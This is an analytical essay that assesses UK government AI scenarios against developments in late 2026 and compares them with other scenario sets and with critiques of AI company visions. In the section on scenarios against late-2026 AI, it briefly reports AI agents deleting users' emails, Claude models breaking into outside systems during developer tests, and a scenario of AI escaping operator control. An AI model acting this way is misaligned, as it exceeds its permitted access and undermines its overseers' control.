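The office also describes its three rates of progress as slower than current trends, in line with them or much faster, but it doesn't settle on what the current trend is. Its introduction cites METR figures in which the time horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have raised the time horizon to only about 39 minutes over the same period. The office sensibly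 warns that its scenarios don't extrapolate from any single benchmark, but an official still can't tell which pace counts as "continued" progress.

The office never states the premise that may matter most for planning, which is that the five futures have much the same technology for the first two years or so. Progress slows after 2028 in the two slow scenarios, and the decisive advances in Transformation Economy and Take-Off come from 2029 onwards. None of the five has a take-off in 2027. A department setting a three-year budget would find few differences in the years it is planning for.

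The first set was better in this respect because it listed turning points for 2025 that could serve as signposts. AI Disappoints began with investors abandoning AI and a brief financial crisis. That didn't happen, and the largest technology firms instead more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. AI "Wild West" began with customers abroad adopting cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states. That roughly happened, starting with the cheaply trained system that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in January 2025. The new set has no such list, and the office asks departments to work out for themselves what to monitor.

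### The scenarios against AI in late 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slower description of what AI can do in 2030. In it, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity, but isn't good at producing novel insights. Mathematics appears only in the description for Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI far outperforms experts in it. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium problem less than three months after the office published the scenarios, so AI has probably already exceeded the slower description in mathematics. In software, that description has AI completing tasks that would take a person days. In November, METR measured a task length of 27 hours, which is more than three working days, though only at a 50% success rate.

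Reliability is further behind. The middle path requires errors to be rare enough for people to trust AI with real work, but Google's exam of easy questions showed that even the best models are still inconsistent. In late 2026, AI's mathematical ability matches the middle path but its reliability is closer to the slow one, so no single capability score can describe it. The office calls progress "jagged", but its capability axis combines several abilities, just as its old "use" axis combined adoption with jobs.

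On the other five axes, the evidence doesn't favour any one scenario.

In Slow Burn, agents misbehave in minor ways, such as deleting a user's emails. The four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems are already more serious than that. Open Frontier includes systems that escape their operators' control, but it links the danger to open models that anyone can download and alter. The break-ins involved closed models during their developer's own tests. Departments that planned for rogue AI only under Open Frontier would therefore overlook the developers of closed models.

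In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and to common standards among allies. Such incidents have now happened, but the American government has so far preferred voluntary measures by companies.

The Transformation Economy scenario looks further from current conditions than it did in June. It requires two American companies to hold nearly all the market and open models to trail the leading models by about 18 months. Khan's count of frontier developers suggests a less concentrated market, and Khanna's estimate for Chinese models, many of which are open, suggests a shorter lag.

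METR's estimate that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic fits the early stages of Take-Off. It fits Augmented Growth just as well, because AI also does much of the research on new AI in that scenario, but with diminishing returns. To tell the two scenarios apart, officials would need to know whether the speed-up is still growing.

The office expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario and perhaps to move from one to another. This is realistic, but it means that no event could show the set to be wrong. Departments can use the scenarios to find weaknesses in their plans, but they would have to add signposts and dates to judge which way the world is going.

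### One set of scenarios for every department

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says in her foreword to the 2026 report that she wants the scenarios to be a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking". If the Treasury and the education ministry test their plans against the same five futures, each can see where its plan relies on something the other expects to fail.

The main exercise the office recommends is a stress test. For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder a policy, whether it would succeed, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. Suppose the government wants to help office workers who lose their jobs to AI. It could retrain them to supervise AI systems, or top up their pay if their next job pays less.

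Retraining works well in Augmented Growth, where many jobs in AI oversight appear, but few such jobs appear in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the new work needs manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the scheme would train people for the wrong jobs. A pay top-up would be useful in every scenario except Augmented Growth, because displaced workers in the other four often have to accept lower wages. But it does nothing for the half of displaced workers who find no job in the two most disruptive futures, and in Transformation Economy tax revenue falls just as welfare costs rise. The top-up does better than retraining in this test, but officials need to work out how to pay for it.

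However, the four scenarios with lower pay are not four separate pieces of evidence, because one team wrote them all and several passages about jobs appear almost word for word in more than one scenario. Climate researchers found that people who share a scenario also share its mistakes. If every department uses the same five scenarios, they will all overlook the same possibilities that the five leave out.

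The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios. In its detailed example of the framework in use, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question for the health service was how to use it. The department so kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and tested its versions of them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

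The department openly left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but these are the two scenarios that test what happens when public attitudes hold back AI in healthcare. A plan to run clinics with fewer administrators could work in all three remaining scenarios and still fail in practice because patients refuse to deal with a machine. That could happen even if the AI were excellent, which is another reason to want a scenario with high capability and low adoption.

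The health department also gave the shared terms new meanings. "Global cooperation" originally covered rivalry, conflict and common standards, but in the health version it covers whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over standards. "Security" became a question of whether rules can manage risk without making Britain less competitive. These are reasonable questions for a health ministry, but if the Foreign Office and the health department both reported that a plan "depends on global cooperation", they could mean different things. Even the 2026 report has two definitions of AGI. Its glossary requires human-level performance on most cognitive tasks, while an annex cites a definition that requires it on any cognitive task. The AI in Augmented Growth arguably meets the first definition but doesn't meet the second.

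Neither of the office's two reports describes an evaluation of whether the scenarios have improved a decision, and the trade press hasn't reported one either. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) covers the launch and the recommended exercises but gives no examples of departments using them. As an easy first step, each department could record its plan before a stress test, then what it changed afterwards and why. In a few years, someone could use these records to check whether the changes had helped.

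### How other scenarios divide up the future

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, meant mainly for European policymakers. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that automates research makes capabilities grow rapidly, and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. Each scenario begins with a list of its assumptions and has two endings.

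The list makes the scenarios much easier to check. "Plateau" assumes that capabilities reach a hard limit, that agents struggle with long tasks and learn to cheat the software that grades them, that adoption is gradual, and that investment dries up. The first assumption has failed so far. METR was still measuring rapid gains in late 2026, by which time the scenario has progress levelling off further. The fourth has failed too. The British office reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025. The assumption about adoption is holding, at least in Britain, and the reruns in Epoch AI's research test suggest that part of the assumption about agents is holding too.

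Listing assumptions also reveals a contradiction in Plateau. Its endings diverge in 2027, when a leading company tries one last time to build a much larger model. In the first ending, the model is only slightly better, and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. In the second, the model works reliably on long tasks, a rival soon releases something similar for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. The second ending may be plausible, but it contradicts the scenario's initial assumption of a hard ceiling.

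"Big AI" assumes that agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, and that a few companies come to dominate the market. It therefore combines the working arrangements of "Augmented Growth" with the market structure of "Transformation Economy".

The table matches both British sets with the centre's scenarios and with the OECD's trajectories. The matches are approximate.

| Kind of future | UK, 2023 set | UK, 2026 set | Centre for Future Generations | OECD |
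|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves little after 2025 | AI Disappoints | No match | Plateau, first ending | Stalls |
| Slower progress, little disruption | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Plateau, first ending | Slows |
| Strong open models, widespread misuse | AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Plateau, second ending | No term for ownership or misuse |
| Steady progress that mostly helps workers | No match | Augmented Growth | Big AI, in part | Continues, but no term for jobs |
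| Steady progress, few companies dominate, many jobs go | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Big AI, in part | Continues, but no term for companies or jobs |
| Very rapid progress | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | The rapid-growth scenarios | Accelerates |
| Very capable AI that few people use | Unpredictable Advanced AI | No match | Not a main variable | No term for use |
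| AI that is able in most ways but can't keep learning | No match | No match | Not a main variable | Forgetful AI |

The scenario sets match most closely on the speed of progress, but even there similar names can mislead. In the OECD's "accelerates" trajectory, AI only has to match people, while in Take-Off it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Officials would need to prepare for AI that works like a capable colleague in the first case, and for systems that nobody can supervise in the second.

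The OECD's trajectories don't cover who owns AI or what happens to jobs. The British set does, but it gives capability a single score, so it can't describe AI that is strong in some abilities and weak in others. A ministry could combine the two by replacing that score with the OECD's nine and keeping the other five British axes. A care-home regulator might then test a plan against a scenario that pairs the OECD's digital-only AI with the high adoption of Transformation Economy. Such AI could take over the paperwork but not lift a patient, so office staff would lose their jobs while the shortage of carers continued.

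## Company visions of AI and the assumptions that critics find in them

AI company leaders publish their own accounts of the future. Unlike the British government's scenarios, these are usually essays for the general public that describe a single future and have no annex of conditions. Critics have examined them using methods from science and technology studies, a field that looks at how science and society shape each other.

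The critics' main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 when they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. An imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future achieved through science and technology, which institutions support and leaders act out in public. It affects which policies seem natural. In a country that associates modern life with nuclear power, for example, a minister has to justify refusing to build reactors but not funding them. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes a loop in which imagined futures help to justify investment, and the resulting advances make the state look like a responsible guardian of the public good.

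Companies can have imaginaries too. But according to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. A chief executive's essay is therefore at most an attempt to create one.

CSET's researchers listed premises by asking what a proposal needs in order to work. A reader looking for an imaginary studies the wording instead, asking who acts, what the writer treats as inevitable and who is missing. The premises of "AI will transform medicine, and hospitals must adapt" include that the software works and that hospitals can afford it. A close reader also notices that the subject of the sentence is AI, although companies build and sell the software. Hospitals can adapt but apparently can't decline, and patients and nurses aren't mentioned. "Companies want to sell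 AI to hospitals, which can decide whether to buy it" fits the same facts but allows for a hospital to refuse.

### Two chief executives' essays

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads two essays in this way. *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is about 1,000 words long and reads like a prophecy. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the next month by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is ten times as long and more scientific in tone. Amodei imagines AI curing most diseases, doubling the human lifespan and bringing an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good.

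Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both. In the "self-exemption move", the writer distances himself from prophets but then makes prophecies of his own. Amodei, for example, says he is put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. "Teleological naturalization" means presenting AI as the next stage of history, so that anyone who objects seems to be resisting history. "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk but immediately making it part of an optimistic story, as when Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive but calls the upside "tremendous". "Implicit indispensability" means hardly mentioning the company while describing a future that nobody could reach without companies like it.

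Barkett looks most closely at a long sentence in which Altman sums up the history of computing. After thousands of years of discovery, Altman writes, "we have figured out how to melt sand", add impurities, arrange it into chips and end up with systems that can create ever more capable AI. Barkett points out that "we" means all of humanity, so no company or investor appears. "Have figured out" presents the achievement as the result of accumulated knowledge rather than of somebody's decision to spend money. Starting from sand makes the path to AI look like a natural process. Altman then suggests that this may be the most consequential "fact" in history so far, where he could have written "decision".

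You can check this reading by naming the people Altman leaves out. "A few companies, with their investors' money, bought enormous numbers of chips to train AI" describes the last part of the same history, and it raises questions that Altman's version doesn't, such as whether they should buy more. Barkett has therefore noticed something real, but he also overreaches. He calls Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" a passive construction, which it isn't. He also says that Altman's "path to the Intelligence Age" implies a destination that exists whatever anyone chooses, but Altman says the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", so people could choose not to build it.

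Barkett anticipates the objection that Amodei is simply hedging, as careful writers do. He replies that caution should narrow the claims that follow, and he thinks the caution in Amodei's preface doesn't. The rest of Amodei's essay does better, listing five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Amodei's main guess is that AI will speed up biology at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But he then says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, so the limits constrain his forecast only loosely.

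Barkett argues more broadly that the two companies' position pushes their leaders to write this kind of essay, whatever their personalities. His evidence is that the two rivals used the same four operations despite having reasons to sound different. He accepts that imitation or a shared interest in reassuring investors and regulators could explain part of the similarity. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only public relations. But if the essays come from the companies' position, Barkett thinks governments need forums where companies must present their interests as commercial and where people name the choices that the essays treat as history.

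Two texts can't establish this. Barkett limits his claim to companies that stress safety, address policymakers, work at the technical frontier and talk about the fate of civilisation, then notes that no other company meets all four conditions. So the claim covers only the two cases it was based on. He also says he has no evidence of how readers responded, and the essays may have persuaded nobody.

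### Three manifestos, four questions

Comparing companies' visions of AI with those of their critics could show which features are peculiar to companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the same four questions to three texts, none by an AI developer. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Another is by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants faster technological progress. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised people. The table summarises the answers.

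| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does the text picture? | Superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development | Intelligence and energy keep growing and bring abundance | Communities shape technology to their needs and refuse harmful systems |
| Who should have power? | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs, through free markets | Marginalised communities, as paid partners in research |
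| What drives technology? | Competition at first, and later AI itself | Ambition and markets | Whoever controls research and its funding |
| What happens without the remedy? | Extinction | Stagnation | AI entrenches inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three, including the critics at DAIR, are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This uses the word too broadly. "The car will hit the wall unless you brake" is a warning that assumes the driver can brake. By the same standard, almost every argument for a policy would be deterministic.

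The critics' narrower finding is more useful. Each text leaves room for only one kind of solution and one kind of person to carry it out, so a reader who accepts its account of the problem seems to have no choice about the solution. But someone could share MIRI's fear of extinction and still prefer, for example, strict liability to a global "off switch".

DAIR and MIRI both reject the premise that people must build whatever they can, though they disagree about which systems are dangerous and who should decide. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not mention this agreement. They describe DAIR as the only one of the three groups to centre on refusing to build a technology, but MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, which is a refusal on a much larger scale.

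Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for such premises in law. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, which assumes officials can tell in advance how dangerous a use will be. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which assumes danger grows with the computing power used in training. Neither assumption is absurd, but both could fail, for instance if a "low-risk" system caused harm in an unexpected setting.

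Their alternative is a "pragmatic" policy that responds to observable outcomes instead of speculative scenarios. It also depends on an assumption, that harm will become visible while there is still time to correct it. Calling the policy pragmatic doesn't answer MIRI's central argument that with superintelligence there won't be time.

### "We must win the AI race" in four layers

In *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998), the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah developed a method for analyzing a familiar claim in four layers: the "litany" of headlines and alarming trends, the social causes behind them, the worldview that makes those causes seem normal, and the myth or metaphor that gives the worldview its emotional force. Each layer suggests a different remedy, because the way people frame a problem determines which solutions they consider and who they expect to act.

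At a workshop in Thailand in 1993, participants applied the layers to Bangkok's traffic. At the litany layer, they described the problem as congestion and pollution and proposed hiring transport consultants. Under social causes, they blamed a shortage of roads and proposed building more. Under worldview, they questioned a model of growth that put wealth and prestige in the capital. They proposed spreading the economy across the country and making rural areas more self-reliant so that people didn't have to leave home, a remedy no traffic model would have produced. Below the worldview layer, they found a story about what it means to be Thai and whether bigger and more Western is better.

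The same steps apply to the claim "we must win the AI race". Its litany consists of reports that China is catching up, and the usual remedy is for the government to help American companies move faster. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up regulation to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that officials and companies use the language of national security to get it.

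*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says that the real race to AGI (which the passage leaves undefined) is mostly between American companies, and that many people who talk about a race with China stand to gain from investment or looser rules. If so, antitrust law or an agreement among the companies might slow the race more than anything the US government says to China. But the same paper quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, in which "every move, every risk was calculated" to stop China from reaching AGI first. This suggests that some officials sincerely believed the US was racing China.

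The underlying worldview treats countries as rivals that can be safe only by staying ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, traces this "AI nationalism" to the realist theory of international relations that guided American policy in the Cold War. In that theory, one country's gain is another's loss. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, both countries could lose, and the remedy would be joint inspections or a shared limit.

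The deepest layer is the metaphor of a race. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* points out that the space race had a finish line, the Moon, and that each side in the arms race could count warheads. AI has no agreed finish line. The metaphor implies an ending that the policy lacks, which is why it is so awkward to ask what the winner would do next. A different metaphor, such as two climbers on the same rope, suggests different behaviour, because both want to reach the top but neither gains if the other falls.

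Analysing the race metaphor cannot show whether China is in fact racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China might feel forced to race if the story takes hold. A premise that was false at first could therefore become true because people acted on it. To find out whether that has happened, an analyst would have to look at Chinese budgets, chip purchases and policy documents.

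Inayatullah acknowledges that his method doesn't forecast, and that people can spend so long questioning a problem that they never design a policy. He also describes a workshop that went badly, in which senior managers at an Australian university tried to apply the layers to a cut in government funding. They found it nearly impossible to think outside the administrative view of money because their jobs depended on it. An AI company's staff might have the same trouble with their company's vision.

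### Letting other people write the future

Visions of AI may reflect the people who write them, and one remedy is to have other people write some. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed how often researchers do this. They searched ten years of papers in a large computer science library, screened 555 and kept 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of those.

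They graded the participation in each study on four levels. At the "consult" level, participants rank or comment on finished scenarios. At the "include" level, they can change the scenarios. At the "collaborate" level, they create scenarios with the researchers, who keep the final say. At the "own" level, participants direct the work and decide the outcome.

| Level | Studies | Who wrote the scenarios |
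|---|---|---|
| Consult | 21 | Experts in 19, experts and non-experts together in 2 |
| Include | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, both in 6, language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, both in 7 |
| Own | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

The other three studies involved no outside participants. Barnett and colleagues correctly say that non-experts played a crucial role in writing or judging the scenarios in 64% of the papers, but that figure includes studies in which non-experts only judged what experts had written. Non-experts had real control in only five studies.

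In one of the five, researchers with a long-standing relationship with the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, joined groups of them on "future walks" through their own communities to discuss what technology might help them, mainly in green energy. The discussions started from the places where the participants lived, not from a technology that somebody wanted to introduce. In a separate project with Imazighen communities in Morocco, illiteracy was a central concern, and the researchers used storyboards because written scenarios would have excluded people who couldn't read. People who debate the future in long essays could easily overlook illiteracy, both as a concern and as a barrier to taking part.

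These examples suggest that non-experts may raise concerns that experts miss, but they don't compare the two groups. Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and judged the scenarios, but not whether non-experts raised anything that experts had missed. A fair test would give both groups the same technology and the same instructions, then have someone who didn't know who wrote each scenario count the concerns that only one group raised.

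Some of the same researchers have tried an approach that takes fewer resources. They first used a language model to write many stories about how AI might cause harm under different versions of a European rule. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), they used scenarios about AI and the news to help members of the public propose who should do what about each harm. This lets people without technical knowledge suggest specific policies, but the scenarios they read first steer them towards some harms and away from others.

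*From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) expresses hope for AI tools that help non-experts write their own stories. These tools do make writing easier to start, but if the model comes from one of the companies whose visions are under discussion, its suggestions may carry that company's assumptions, and inexperienced writers are the least likely to notice.

### Whether the critics are right

A premise can be convenient for a company and still be true. A drug company profits if people believe its drug works, and the drug may work anyway. Knowing who gains from a claim is a good reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't replace checking.

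Close readings are also hard to prove wrong, because a critic can interpret opposite features of a text as support for the same theory. Barkett treats Amodei's confidence as prophecy and his modesty as a way to make the prophecy credible. Amodei's essay mentions Anthropic only twice, and Barkett takes this as a sign that the company's importance is implicit. If the essay had mentioned Anthropic often, a critic could have called it an advertisement.

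Researchers could test whether Barkett's four operations are distinctive of essays by AI executives. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines large-scale text analysis with interviews to study how people talk about AI. A similar project could remove the names from a few hundred optimistic essays by AI executives, executives in other industries and academics, and ask trained readers to mark the four operations. If academics used them as often as AI executives did, the operations would be common to optimistic essays in general and would reveal little about AI companies.

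Critics have their own pictures of the future. In *Love, Power, and Spirit*, Milojević and Inayatullah (2026) offer four scenarios, from a "Techbrotopia" of corporate predation to the "co-evolution" of humans, AI and spirit. Readers can tell from the names which future they are meant to prefer before they have read any evidence. This doesn't discredit the critics, any more than Altman's optimism discredits him, but they should answer the same questions about who acts and who is missing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument about AI forecasts, that worldviews are bundles, applies to the critics too.

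Progress in 2026 makes it possible to test a premise held by each side. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) called "general purpose" a greatly misleading marketing term for language models. He argued that they statistically recombine their training texts and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still wrote in *AI as Social Technology* that language models produce text that only "loosely" approximates human reasoning.

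Neither description easily fits Anthropic's December proof about infinite-dimensional spaces, because no existing text contained the answer. Calling the proof a very elaborate recombination would make the word too broad to exclude anything. The same kinds of model also write and publish software, so Rehak was wrong about how general they would be. But the failures in Google's exam of easy questions and in Hong's tests of real work support his claim that it takes knowledge of the context to tell whether an answer is useful.

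Altman's vision assumes steady progress towards an Intelligence Age. That assumption was convenient for OpenAI, and METR's measurements show that progress has continued so far.

That doesn't show the progress was inevitable. Barkett draws on sociologists who study how promises about a technology attract the money, staff and political support that help to fulfil them. A forecast that attracts such support can come true even though people could have chosen otherwise. Altman was at least as confident about work, writing that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". That claim has hardly been tested, because most British firms still don't use AI.
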